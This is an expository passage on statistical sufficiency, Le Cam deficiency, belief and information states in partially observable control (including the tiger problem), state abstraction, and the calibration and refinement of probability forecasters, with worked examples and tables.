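Small errors can add up over repeated decisions. Someone who makes the bet above on 100 independent occasions loses 7.5 on average by keeping only $T$. When each step depends on earlier ones, an error can also change later steps. Akdemir shows that if each step's simulated response is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one after every possible history, the distributions of complete histories differ by at most $n\varepsilon$ after $n$ steps. With an error of 0.075 per step, this bound exceeds 1 after 14 steps and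 no longer rules anything out. The condition must also hold for histories that only the simulated process would reach.

### Learning objectives based on deficiency

Machine-learning researchers took up deficiency to study what makes a learned representation useful for many tasks. Van Rooyen and Williamson (2014), in *Le Cam meets LeCun*, defined *generic features* as a representation of $X$ that works nearly as well as $X$ for every learning problem with a given distribution of $X$, whatever the states, the prior, the loss and the relation between the states and $X$. They proved that the hardest such problem is to reconstruct $X$. For losses between 0 and 1, the worst increase in Bayes risk is therefore the lowest possible probability of reconstructing $X$ incorrectly from the representation.

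This partly explains why *autoencoders*, networks trained to reconstruct their input from a compressed version of it, can produce useful features. Van Rooyen and Williamson also showed that when several layers compress the data in turn, the total reconstruction error is at most the sum of the layers' errors.

But the requirement is very strict. In the four-outcome example, one can identify $X$ from $T$ only half the time, so the error of $T$ as a generic feature is 0.5 instead of 0.075. The mean of a normal sample is sufficient for the unknown population mean, but nobody can reconstruct the individual observations from it. Van Rooyen and Williamson acknowledged that practical features might not need to work for every loss and prior, and left the theory of narrower sets of losses open.

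Banerjee and Montúfar (2018), in *The Variational Deficiency Bottleneck*, used a related quantity, which they called a deficiency, in a training objective. It measures how closely a decoder can reproduce the true label probabilities $P(y \mid x)$ when paired with the best encoder for it. They modified the *information bottleneck*, a method that trains an encoder to keep as little information as possible about the input while preserving information about the label. The deficiency replaces the part of the objective that rewards information about the label.

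This quantity differs from Le Cam's by using the average Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of the worst-case total variation distance, and by applying its random rule to the decoder's input instead of the experiment's output. Banerjee and Montúfar proved that it equals the increase in Bayes risk under *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. It therefore covers only decision problems that use that loss.

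One of their examples shows the difference. A signal $X$ reveals a fair coin toss $Y$ with probability 5/6 and is otherwise blank, and $Z$ is a copy of $X$ that erases one in five of its values at random. The deficiency they define is zero here, because a blank means the same thing in both signals, and so does a revealed value. But $Z$ is blank twice as often, so someone who guesses $Y$ from $Z$ is wrong with probability 1/6, compared with 1/12 from $X$. Le Cam's deficiency of $Z$ relative to $X$ is 1/12.

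In their experiments, the new objective gave representations that were more compressed than those from the standard variational version of the information bottleneck but kept the same information about the label. It also made classifiers more robust on corrupted versions of two image data sets.

*Le Cam Distortion* (Akdemir, 2025) applies the direction of deficiency to *domain adaptation*, where a model trained on one kind of data must work on another. A common method makes the representations of both kinds of data indistinguishable. If one kind is much noisier, this can remove information that only the clean data contain. Akdemir instead trained a random rule to degrade clean data until they resembled the noisy data, then trained the model on both the clean and the simulated data. If the simulation is accurate in every state, a decision rule has nearly the same risk on simulated and real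 noisy data.

The main test used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with blur and noise added to make the degraded version. CycleGAN, a network that learns to translate images in both directions, represented the matching approach.

| Method | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on degraded images |
|---|---|---|
| Training on clean images only | 81.0% | 17.5% |
| CycleGAN | 46.3% | 34.7% |
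| Simulated degradation | 81.2% | 26.5% |

Simulation preserved the accuracy on clean images, but CycleGAN did better on the degraded ones. The test also favoured the simulator, because Akdemir gave it the same two kinds of degradation, blur and noise, that had produced the target images. The simulator learned a blur of 0.43 and noise of 0.12, while the true values were 0.50 and 0.10.

Results on other tasks were mixed. In a simple control problem with noisy readings, the simulation method had an average return of −25.3, compared with −48.6 for training on clean readings and −1290.2 for matching representations (higher is better). But on a simulated hopping robot with limited training, it scored about 37, while training on clean data scored about 959. On synthetic genetic data, it estimated population frequencies slightly better than a standard statistical method (a correlation of 0.999 versus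 0.986) but recovered individual gene variants slightly less accurately.

None of these results measures a deficiency. Akdemir states that the theory uses the best of all possible random rules and total variation distance, while the experiments search a limited family of rules and use *maximum mean discrepancy*. This measure compares the averages of certain functions over two samples. The guarantees therefore hold only if the family contains a good enough rule and the measure detects the remaining errors. In one check, two distributions had a total variation distance of about 0.40, but their measured discrepancy was close to zero. In another, the learned noise level was 1.67 when the true one was 5.

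Unlabelled data are also a problem, because deficiency requires an accurate simulation for each state separately. With two equally common classes, a simulator that swaps them can match the overall distribution of images perfectly and still be wrong for every class. In *Approximate Computation*, Akdemir accepts that a small overall mismatch does not imply a small mismatch in each state. *Le Cam Distortion* also wrongly characterizes sufficiency by $\delta(X,T)=0$, which holds for every statistic, and an appendix derives a deficiency of at least 8.49, although no deficiency can exceed 1.

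More recent work measures the loss for a particular use instead. Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, studied a controller that decides whether a language model should help with a request, ask for clarification or refuse. The controller's input was the policy in force and whether each of two features of the model's internal activity was on or off. Human raters scored responses on a loss scale from 0 to 1, and Li and Shen calculated the lowest average loss possible with this input on 96 cases for SmolLM2. For one set of features, it was 0.1166 higher than with full information about each case, and for another set it was 0.1082 higher.

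Deficiency would be much less informative here. Full information identifies each case exactly, so if two cases give the controller the same input, no rule can regenerate both with an error below 0.5. The deficiency is therefore at least 0.5 whether the merged cases call for the same response or for opposite ones.

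## What a controller must remember when it cannot see the state, from 1965

Most of the decision-makers so far receive their data once and then choose an action. A robot finding its way around a building has to keep acting, and each move affects what its sensors report next. Storing every past reading would take ever more memory, so the robot needs a summary of its history. The summary must be good enough for choosing the next action, and the robot must be able to update it from the next reading alone, because it no longer has the earlier ones.

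The standard model of this problem is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. At each step, the world is in a hidden state $s$. The agent takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r(s,a)$, which is a loss with the sign reversed. The world then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$, and the agent receives an observation $o$ with probability $P(o \mid s',a)$. The next state depends on the past only through the current state and action. The agent maximizes its expected total reward, where a reward $k$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^k$ and the *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1.

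### The belief state

The *belief state* $b$ is the posterior over the hidden state given all past actions and observations. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new belief is

$$b'(s') = \frac{P(o \mid s',a)\,\sum_s P(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s)}{P(o \mid b,a)}.$$

The sum gives the probability of each new state based on the old belief and the action, and the factor in front of it applies Bayes' rule to the observation. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. The update needs only the old belief, the action and the observation, so the agent can discard all earlier actions and observations.

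*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) illustrates this with a corridor of four squares. The agent recognizes the goal, square 3, when it gets there, but the other three squares look the same. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent west. A wall stops it at either end. The agent is equally likely to start in any square except the goal.

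| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Goal | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial belief | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| After moving east, before looking | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| After not seeing the goal | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| After a second move east without seeing the goal | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

The agent never observes its position directly, but two failures to find the goal make it fairly confident that it is in square 4.

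To show that the belief state is enough for optimal control, we can work backwards from the last action. With one action left, the best expected reward is the largest value of $\sum_s b(s)\,r(s,a)$ over the actions, which depends on the history only through $b$. Now suppose that the best attainable value with $k-1$ actions left is a function $V_{k-1}$ of the belief. With $k$ actions left, the belief and the chosen action determine the expected immediate reward and the probability of each observation. The update formula then gives the next belief $b^{a,o}$, so

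$$V_k(b) = \max_a \Big[\sum_s b(s)\,r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_o P(o \mid b,a)\,V_{k-1}(b^{a,o})\Big].$$

The right-hand side depends only on $b$, so two histories with the same belief have the same value and the same best actions, however many steps remain. The argument extends to an unlimited number of steps because discounting makes rewards after step $k$ negligible when $k$ is large.

This method, called *dynamic programming*, turns the problem into one where the agent can see the state, because the state is now the agent's own belief, which it always knows. The approach dates from 1965, when Åström used the belief as the state in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* and Striebel's *Sufficient statistics in the optimum control of stochastic systems* brought the statistical idea of sufficiency into control.

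A summary that loses no value under any reward function can't be coarser than the belief state. Merging two histories of the same length that lead to different beliefs loses value under some reward function, just as merging two different posteriors does in a single decision.

A complete plan for the next $k$ steps, including how to respond to each observation, has an expected reward that is linear in $b$. At each $b$, $V_k$ is the largest of these linear functions, so it is convex and piecewise linear, as *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* showed. It plays the same role as the concave minimum loss $r(q)$ in a single decision, with the sign reversed. A more informative sensor spreads the beliefs further apart, and because $V_k$ is convex, this can't lower the attainable value if the rewards and movements stay the same.

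### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues also describe a problem in which an agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the door with the prize gives a reward of 10, and opening the one with the tiger gives a reward of −100. The agent can instead listen, which gives a reward of −1 and correctly indicates the tiger's side with probability 0.85. After the agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side and the problem starts again.

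Each sound multiplies the odds that the tiger is on the indicated side by $0.85/0.15 = 17/3$. A sound from the left and one from the right cancel out, so the belief depends only on the *net count* $n$, the number of sounds from the left minus the number from the right since a door was last opened:

$$P(\text{tiger on the left}) = \frac{1}{1 + (3/17)^n}.$$

The probability is 0.85 for a net count of one and about 0.97 for a net count of two. An agent can therefore store the net count, a whole number, instead of the probability.

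The agent must then decide how large a lead to wait for before opening the opposite door. The following table uses $\gamma = 0.95$, and its last two columns give the total value of opening now and of listening now, if the agent acts optimally afterwards.

| Lead of one side | Probability that the tiger is there | Immediate reward from opening the other door | Total value of opening | Total value of listening |
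|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | −45.0 | −26.6 | 19.4 |
| 1 | 0.850 | −6.5 | 11.9 | 21.4 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 6.7 | 25.1 | 24.4 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 9.4 | 27.8 | 25.4 |

The best policy is to listen until the controller has heard the tiger on one side two more times than on the other. After one sound, the controller knows which side is likelier, but a 15 per cent risk of the tiger is too high to open a door. The most probable state is not a good enough summary, because it is the same after a lead of one sound or two, but the best action is different.

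The same policy is optimal for every discount factor between 0 and 1. To calculate its value $V$ from even odds, note that the first two sounds agree with probability $0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.745$. If they disagree, the agent is back at even odds. This gives

$$V = \frac{4.975\gamma^2 - \gamma - 1}{(1-\gamma)(1 + \gamma + 0.745\gamma^2)}.$$

The value is 19.4 for $\gamma = 0.95$ and 1.9 for $\gamma = 0.75$. At a lead of two, the advantage of opening over listening again falls from about 7.7 for $\gamma$ near 0 to about 0.43 for $\gamma$ near 1, but stays positive.

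Kaelbling and colleagues call a diagram of such a policy a *plan graph*. It consists of memory states, each with an action, and arrows that show which memory state follows each observation. The tiger problem needs only five memory states. In three of them, the agent listens, with a lead of one on the left, no lead, or a lead of one on the right. In the other two, it opens one of the doors. Someone who knows the model can work out the belief from the memory state, but the controller only follows the arrows, without calculating probabilities.

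Another controller also has five memory states but does much worse. It opens a door when the last two sounds agree. The only difference is that, after a sound from the left followed by one from the right, it remembers the one from the right instead of returning to "no lead". If the next sound also comes from the right, it opens the left door with a net lead of only one. At $\gamma = 0.95$, its value is 12.0 instead of 19.4, because it keeps track of the most recent sound rather than the net lead.

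The number of memory states an optimal controller needs depends on the details of the problem. When Kaelbling and colleagues reduced the accuracy of listening from 0.85 to 0.65, the agent needed a lead of five, which takes 11 memory states. They knew of no general bound on how many memory states a problem of a given size might need. For some problems, no finite controller is optimal.

A summary is also sufficient only relative to the model. An agent that believes its hearing is 85 per cent accurate when it is 65 per cent accurate still opens a door at a lead of two. The tiger is then on the indicated side with probability 0.775, not the 0.97 the agent calculates, and opening the other door loses 14.7 on average.

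### Information states

The net count and the belief are both examples of an *information state*. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a function $Z_t$ of the history $H_t$ that meets two conditions for every action $a$:

- **Predicting reward.** The expected reward from taking $a$ is the same given $Z_t$ as given the whole history.
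- **Predicting itself.** The distribution of $Z_{t+1}$ after taking $a$ is the same given $Z_t$ as given the whole history.

The earlier proof uses only these two properties of the belief state. If the value with $k-1$ actions left is a function of $Z_{t+1}$, then the two properties imply that the value with $k$ actions left is a function of $Z_t$. An optimal policy can therefore depend on the history only through $Z_t$.

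A summary of the history must predict both the reward and the next summary. Suppose someone hears at breakfast where an afternoon meeting will take place, and no morning reward depends on the location. A summary that leaves out the location until the afternoon still predicts every morning reward. But the afternoon summary includes the location, which can be predicted from the full history but not from the morning summary.

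An information state doesn't have to predict everything the agent will see. Subramanian and colleagues give the example of a visible state with two parts that evolve independently, where the reward depends only on the first. The first part is an information state even though it doesn't predict the second. Similarly, an agent in a room with a television showing random noise doesn't have to remember the noise. An information state can therefore be coarser than the belief state, which has to work for every reward function.

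Other examples show how much the best summary depends on the problem.

| Problem | An information state |
|---|---|
| The agent sees the current state | The current state |
| The agent sees the state after a fixed delay | The latest state seen and the actions taken since then |
| Position on a line, with rewards and movements that are symmetric about zero | The distance from zero |
| Linear movements, normally distributed noise and quadratic costs | The mean of the belief |
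| A machine that wears out unseen between inspections | Its condition after the last inspection or repair, and the time since then |

In the example with normally distributed noise, the mean is enough because the spread of the belief doesn't depend on the observations, so the agent can calculate the spread in advance. For the machine, Subramanian and colleagues point out that the summary doesn't depend on the probabilities of wear. A maintenance engineer can record the last known condition and the time since then before knowing how fast the machine deteriorates, and then learn from experience when to inspect it. Calculating a belief would require those probabilities from the start.

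The five memory states of the tiger controller are not an information state, because the definition covers every action, including listening again at a lead of two. The lead may then become three, and a controller that can't count beyond two can't predict the reward from opening a door. An agent that follows the optimal policy never reaches a lead of three, so this doesn't affect it. But if the loss from meeting the tiger rises from 100 to 1,000, opening a door at a lead of two loses 20.5 on average, while opening one at a lead of four earns 9.0. An agent with the full net count can adapt to the new penalty by listening until its lead is larger, which an agent that stops counting at two can't do.

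### Representing the state by predictions

An agent can also summarize its history without referring to hidden states. Littman, Sutton and Singh, in *Predictive Representations of State* (2001), represent the state of a system by predictions about future observations. A *test* is a sequence of actions and observations, such as listening twice and hearing a sound from the left both times. Its prediction is the probability of getting those observations if the agent takes those actions. A *predictive state representation* is a list of these predictions that is enough to calculate the prediction for every other test.

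In the tiger problem, let $p$ be the probability that the tiger is on the left. The predicted probability that the next sound comes from the left is $0.15 + 0.7p$. It is 0.5 at the start, 0.745 after one sound from the left and 0.829 after two. Each prediction corresponds to exactly one belief, so the agent could store that prediction instead of the belief or the net count.

Littman and colleagues proved that a linear predictive state representation needs no more predictions than the smallest POMDP model of the system has hidden states. In a model with $n$ hidden states, each test $q$ has a list of $n$ probabilities $u_s(q)$, one for its success from each hidden state $s$. At most $n$ of these lists can be linearly independent, and every other list is a linear combination of those in a largest independent set. The prediction for $q$ after history $h$ is $\sum_s b(s)\,u_s(q)$, where $b(s)$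 is the probability of state $s$ given $h$. The predictions for the tests in that set therefore determine all the others by fixed linear formulas.

These predictions can also be updated from one step to the next. After the agent takes action $a$ and observes $o$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(q \mid h,a,o) = \frac{P(a,o \text{ followed by } q \mid h)}{P(a,o \mid h)}.$$

The numerator and denominator are both predictions for tests after the old history, so the agent can calculate them from its current list. The method is attractive for learning because the agent can check its predictions against what it observes, whereas it never sees the hidden state.

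But predicting observations doesn't guarantee good decisions. Subramanian and colleagues note that a predictive state representation need not predict rewards. Suppose a silent switch moves a prize from one box to another, and no later observation reveals which box it is in. Pressing the switch changes which box is better but leaves the predictions for all tests the same. Counting the reward as part of the observation solves this, because the tests then include opening a box and finding the prize.

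### What an abstraction has to preserve

The tiger controller raises the question of how much one can discard if only the best action matters. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) studied this for problems where the agent sees the state but merges some states to shrink the problem. In a POMDP, the belief can take the place of the state.

They defined five kinds of merging, or *abstraction*, each allowing at least as much merging as the one before. Walsh, Li and Littman summarize what each kind guarantees in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. Planning here means calculating a policy from a model of the merged states. *Q-learning* instead estimates the long-run value of each action in each state from experience, adjusting the estimate after every step.

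| States may share a label if they have the same … | Planning with merged states | Q-learning with merged states |
|---|---|---|
| rewards and probabilities of moving to each merged state | Optimal | Optimal |
| value for every action under every policy | Optimal | Optimal |
| value for every action, with optimal behaviour afterwards | Optimal | Optimal |
| best action and value for that action | Optimal | Values may never settle, but the resulting policy is optimal |
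| best action | Can fail | Can fail |

The strictest abstraction matches the definition of an information state. It merges states only if they have equal rewards and equal probabilities of moving to each merged state, so the label predicts both the reward and the next label. The coarsest abstraction resembles a decision-sufficient representation, since it separates states only if they call for different actions.

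The coarsest abstraction can be enough for acting but not for learning how to act, as a small example shows. At a fork, an agent can go left to room 1 for no immediate reward or right to room 2 for a reward of 1. Going right is the better action in both rooms. It earns 10 in room 1 and 0 in room 2, while going left earns −1 in either room. The episode then ends, and there is no discounting.

The best policy is to go left at the fork and then right, which earns 10. An agent can follow this policy without knowing which room it is in, so the abstraction may merge the two rooms. But a learner that merges them gives both the same value $v$. At the fork, going left then seems to be worth $v$ and going right $1 + v$. The learner therefore goes right whatever $v$ is, and earns 1 instead of 10.

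The labels can express the best policy, but they omit the difference in value that the agent needs to find it. An abstraction that also preserves the value of the best action must keep the rooms separate, because they are worth 10 and 0. Walsh and colleagues note that methods that search policies directly may still work with the coarsest abstraction. In this example, an agent that tried complete policies would find that going left and then right earns the most.

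The abstraction that preserves the best action and its value can merge states in which the other actions have different values. The average value of such an action then depends on how often the agent visits each of the merged states. These frequencies change as the agent learns, so its value estimates may never settle. They do converge if the agent collects its experience under a fixed policy.

In a grid problem by Walsh and colleagues, the agent can move, change a colour or advance a counter, but the last two are never optimal. With ten possible colours and ten counter values, each grid position corresponds to 100 states. An abstraction that preserves the values of all actions under optimal behaviour can drop the counter but must keep the colour, because the penalty for changing the colour depends on the current one. This leaves ten states per position. An abstraction that preserves only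 the best action and its value needs just the position. The horizontal coordinate alone is enough to determine the best action, but planning with it gives a worse policy.

### Approximate information states

These abstractions merge only states that agree exactly on the chosen property. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, point out that exact abstraction doesn't help in environments where no two situations are exactly alike, so they studied the effects of merging nearly equivalent states.

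Subramanian and colleagues extended this idea to histories. An *approximate information state* is a summary together with a model that predicts the reward and the next summary. For every history and action, the predicted reward must be within $\varepsilon$ of the true expected reward, and the predicted distribution of the next summary within $\delta$ of the true one. The distance between distributions can be total variation, as with Le Cam's deficiency, but other distances also work.

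Suppose an agent calculates the best policy for this approximate model and follows it in the real environment. With unlimited steps and discount factor $\gamma$, its expected total reward after any history is lower than the best attainable value by at most

$$\frac{2\,(\varepsilon + \gamma\,\rho\,\delta)}{1-\gamma}.$$

The number $\rho$ measures how much an error in predicting the next summary can affect the calculated value. For total variation as defined earlier, $\rho$ is the difference between the highest and lowest values the model assigns to any summary.

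The proof compares the true and approximate values one step at a time. At each step, the reward prediction adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$, and the prediction of the next summary adds at most $\rho\delta$, discounted by one step. The bound is twice the sum of these errors over all future steps because the approximate value can be too low for the best policy and too high for the policy chosen using the approximate model.

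The bound grows quickly as the agent gives more weight to later rewards. If the predicted rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\rho$ is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. The following table sets $\rho$ to this upper limit and both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ to 0.01.

| Discount factor | Highest possible total reward | Guaranteed limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 8.0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 200 |

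For $\gamma = 0.99$, the guarantee is uninformative, because the agent can't lose more than 100 anyway. It still improves on the earlier bound by Abel and colleagues, which, according to Subramanian and colleagues, grows with the cube of $1/(1-\gamma)$ rather than the square.

A summary can also lose much less value than its guarantee allows. In the tiger problem, suppose the summary gives the net count but reports any lead of two or more as "two". Opening the better door at such a lead earns between 6.7 and 10 on average, depending on the true lead, so the best single prediction is off by up to 1.66. The probability that another sound reduces the reported lead to one is 0.171 if the true lead is two and zero if it is larger, so the best single prediction is off by up to 0.086. For $\gamma = 0.95$, $\rho$ is then 6.9 and the bound on the loss is about 89, but the policy calculated from this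 summary is optimal, so the actual loss is zero. The bound is much larger because it covers every history and every action, and the large errors concern actions this policy never takes and leads it never reaches.

This definition is useful in practice mainly because an agent can learn such a summary without knowing the hidden states or the probabilities that govern them. Researchers had long trained recurrent neural networks, which update an internal summary after each observation, to act in partially observed environments. Subramanian and colleagues note that these networks performed well on benchmarks but had no guarantee of being close to optimal. They proposed training the summary to reduce the errors in predicting both the reward and the next summary, while the agent learns a policy that uses it.

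Training reduces these errors on the histories the agent encounters, but the bound depends on the largest errors over all histories. A network with a small average error may therefore have no useful guarantee, especially if a change of policy leads the agent to unfamiliar histories.

Later work has extended the approach to agents that limit the worst possible outcome without assigning probabilities to disturbances. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) proves that the loss from using an approximate summary is bounded in this setting too. Its learning experiment uses a toy problem with simple dynamics, and the paper leaves the choice of neural networks and training methods for larger problems to future research.

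## Comparing forecasters by calibration and refinement, from 1982

A forecaster summarizes evidence for other people, unlike the controllers in the previous section, which summarize their history for their own use. For example, a meteorologist may represent satellite images and pressure readings as a 30 per cent chance of rain. One person may use that number to decide whether to carry an umbrella and another to decide whether to cancel a concert, and the meteorologist usually knows neither person's losses.

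The statisticians Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg introduced a way to compare probability forecasters in 1982. *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (1983) describes a forecaster by two functions: $\nu(a)$ is how often the forecaster announces the probability $a$, and $\rho(a)$ is how often the event happens on those occasions. A forecaster is *calibrated* if $\rho(a) = a$ for every probability they announce. For example, it rains on 30 per cent of the days for which a calibrated forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain.

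Calibrated forecasts can still be useless. If it rains on one day in five, a forecaster who says "20 per cent" every day is calibrated but tells people nothing beyond the long-run frequency of rain, or *base rate*.

### Refinement as the Blackwell order

DeGroot and Fienberg therefore added a second comparison. A calibrated forecaster $F$ is *at least as refined* as a calibrated forecaster $G$ if someone who hears only $F$ can imitate $G$. There must be a random rule $K$ that turns each forecast $a$ from $F$ into an artificial forecast $b$, with

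$$\sum_a K(b \mid a)\,\nu_F(a) = \nu_G(b) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_a K(b \mid a)\,a\,\nu_F(a) = b\,\nu_G(b).$$

The first condition gives the artificial forecasts the same frequencies as $G$'s. The second makes them calibrated.

These conditions hold exactly when $G$ is a garbling of $F$. If the base rate is $\mu$, a calibrated forecaster announces $a$ with probability $a\,\nu(a)/\mu$ when the event happens and $(1-a)\,\nu(a)/(1-\mu)$ when it doesn't. Dividing the second condition by $\mu$ gives the garbling equation for $Y=1$. Subtracting the second condition from the first and dividing by $1-\mu$ gives the equation for $Y=0$. The same steps in reverse recover both conditions. Refinement is therefore the Blackwell order applied to calibrated forecasters, so a more refined forecaster is at least as useful in every decision problem.

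Among calibrated forecasters, the least refined always announces the base rate, and the most refined announces only 0 or 1 and is always right. Many pairs of forecasters between these extremes cannot be ranked by refinement.

### Splitting a score into two terms

A loss for probability forecasts is *proper* if announcing one's actual probability minimizes the expected loss, and *strictly proper* if every other announcement does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper. Write $\bar L(p,a) = p\,L(1,a) + (1-p)\,L(0,a)$ for the expected loss of announcing $a$ when the event has probability $p$. For a proper loss, the lowest expected loss is $r(p) = \bar L(p,p)$. Adding and subtracting $r(\rho(a))$ splits a forecaster's average loss into two terms:

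$$\sum_a \nu(a)\,\bar L(\rho(a),a) = \underbrace{\sum_a \nu(a)\big[\bar L(\rho(a),a) - r(\rho(a))\big]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\sum_a \nu(a)\,r(\rho(a))}_{\text{refinement}}.$$

The calibration term is never negative, and for a strictly proper loss it is zero only if the forecaster is calibrated. The refinement term is the Bayes risk of someone who hears the forecast and knows how often the event occurs after each forecast value. Because $r$ is concave, a more refined forecaster never has a higher refinement term. For the Brier score, the calibration term is the average of $(a-\rho(a))^2$ and the refinement term is the average of $\rho(a)(1-\rho(a))$.

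Suppose three forecasters see the observation $X$ from the four-outcome example. The *detailed* forecaster announces the posterior, which is 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.9. The *coarse* forecaster announces 0.25 after the two lower outcomes and 0.75 after the two higher ones. The *reversed* forecaster announces 1 minus the posterior, so 0.9 when the posterior is 0.1. The table also includes a *constant* forecaster who always says 0.5. The last two columns of the table give the expected loss of a user who has the 4-to-1 loss and acts at a threshold of 0.8.

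| Forecaster | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score | 4-to-1 loss at face value | 4-to-1 loss after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 0 | 0.165 | 0.165 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Coarse | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reversed | 0.34 | 0.165 | 0.505 | 1.375 | 0.375 |
| Constant | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A user who takes the reversed forecasts at face value does much worse than one with no forecast. But a user who knows the forecaster's record can subtract each forecast from 1 and do as well as with the detailed forecaster. The reversed forecasts are sufficient for $Y$, unlike the coarse ones. Sufficiency concerns what a user could achieve by recalibrating the forecasts, while calibration concerns a user who takes them at face value.

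Two forecasters can announce the same numbers and give very different amounts of information. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) describe a place where it rains every other day and a forecaster says 75 per cent before each rainy day and 25 per cent before each dry one. Unlike the coarse forecaster, who uses the same two numbers, this one is not calibrated, but a user who knows the record can predict the weather perfectly. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.0625, all from the calibration term.

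Foster and Hart argue against testing expertise by calibration, because a forecaster can always make the calibration term arbitrarily small in the long run. They also show that a user can gain calibration without losing the forecaster's expertise, even without knowing the record in advance. The user can replace each announced number with the frequency of the event on earlier occasions when the forecaster announced that number.

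Recalibration can't restore evidence that the forecaster discarded, so the coarse forecaster's Brier score is still 0.0225 higher than the detailed forecaster's after recalibration. In *Calibrating sufficiently*, Tasche (2021) calls this *grouping loss* and warns that it is easy to overlook when calibrating classifiers. A table of announced probabilities and observed frequencies shows no fault in the coarse forecaster.

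Calibration also depends on what the user already knows. *Calibration and the Expert Problem* suggests that neither calibration nor refinement can be usefully defined independently of the decision-maker. DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, calls an expert calibrated if you would adopt their forecast as your own probability.

By this definition, hearing one expert can change whether another is calibrated for you. In one of DeGroot's examples, two experts each announce 0.25 or 0.75, and the event happens exactly when they agree. Both say 0.25 in 1/16 of cases, and both say 0.75 in 9/16. Each expert alone is calibrated. For instance, the first says 0.25 in 4/16 of cases, and the event happens in the quarter of those where the second agrees. But if both say 0.25, the event is certain. Neither expert is more refined than the other, yet someone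 who hears both always knows whether the event will happen.

### Scores as mixtures of threshold decisions

A proper score ranks all forecasters, including pairs that refinement leaves unranked, but different proper scores can rank the same forecasters differently. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, explained why by connecting scores to yes-or-no decisions.

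Suppose acting when $Y=0$ costs $\theta$, and failing to act when $Y=1$ costs $1-\theta$. A person who takes the forecast $a$ at face value acts if $a$ is above the threshold $\theta$. Let $L_\theta(y,a)$ be their loss. The 4-to-1 loss is five times the loss with $\theta = 0.8$. Apart from technical exceptions and terms that don't depend on the forecast, every proper loss for a two-valued state is a mixture of these threshold losses with some weights $w(\theta) \ge 0$:

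$$L(y,a) = \int_0^1 L_\theta(y,a)\,w(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

The Brier score gives every threshold a weight of 2. If $Y=0$, everyone with a threshold below the forecast $a$ acts wrongly, and their weighted losses add up to $\int_0^a 2\theta\,d\theta = a^2$. If $Y=1$, everyone with a threshold above $a$ wrongly fails to act, and their weighted losses add up to $\int_a^1 2(1-\theta)\,d\theta = (1-a)^2$. For other smooth losses, the weight is $-r''(\theta)$, where $r(\theta)$ is the lowest expected loss when the probability that $Y=1$ is $\theta$. Log loss has weight $1/(\theta(1-\theta))$, which is largest near 0 and 1.

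Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, interprets the weight as the probability of facing a decision with that threshold, multiplied by the expected stakes. The Brier score is right for someone who will be offered a ticket that pays $2 if the event happens, at a random price between $0 and $2. Log loss better suits someone insuring a house, for whom a fire risk of 0.01 is very different from one of 0.0001. But Levinstein notes that even this person may not care whether the risk is one in a million or one in ten million.

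Users with different thresholds can therefore prefer different forecasters. Suppose one forecaster sees signal $A$ from the section on Blackwell's theorem and announces the posterior, 0.25 or 0.75, while another sees signal $B$ and announces 0, 0.5 or 1. Both are calibrated. The forecaster with $A$ has the better Brier score, 0.1875 compared with 0.2125, and is better for every threshold between about 0.294 and 0.706. The forecaster with $B$ is better for all other thresholds between 0 and 1.

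The mixture also shows which users a miscalibrated forecast harms. If the event happens 40 per cent of the time when a forecaster announces 0.6, only users with thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6 take the wrong action.

Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, made this practical with the *Murphy diagram*, which plots each forecaster's average loss against the threshold. If one forecaster's curve is never above the other's, that forecaster does at least as well under every proper score. This is equivalent to being at least as refined when both forecasters are calibrated; otherwise, the diagram compares their forecasts as issued, without correcting the calibration.

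### Guarantees for users with unknown losses

A machine-learning model that outputs probabilities is a forecaster in this sense, and the people who train it often don't know how others will use it. Training it for a low Brier score doesn't protect every user. Suppose the coarse forecaster becomes overconfident and announces 0.1 and 0.9 instead of 0.25 and 0.75. Its Brier score rises to 0.21, which is still better than the constant forecaster's 0.25. But a user with the 4-to-1 loss now acts after hearing 0.9 and has an expected loss of 0.625, compared with 0.5 from following the constant forecast.

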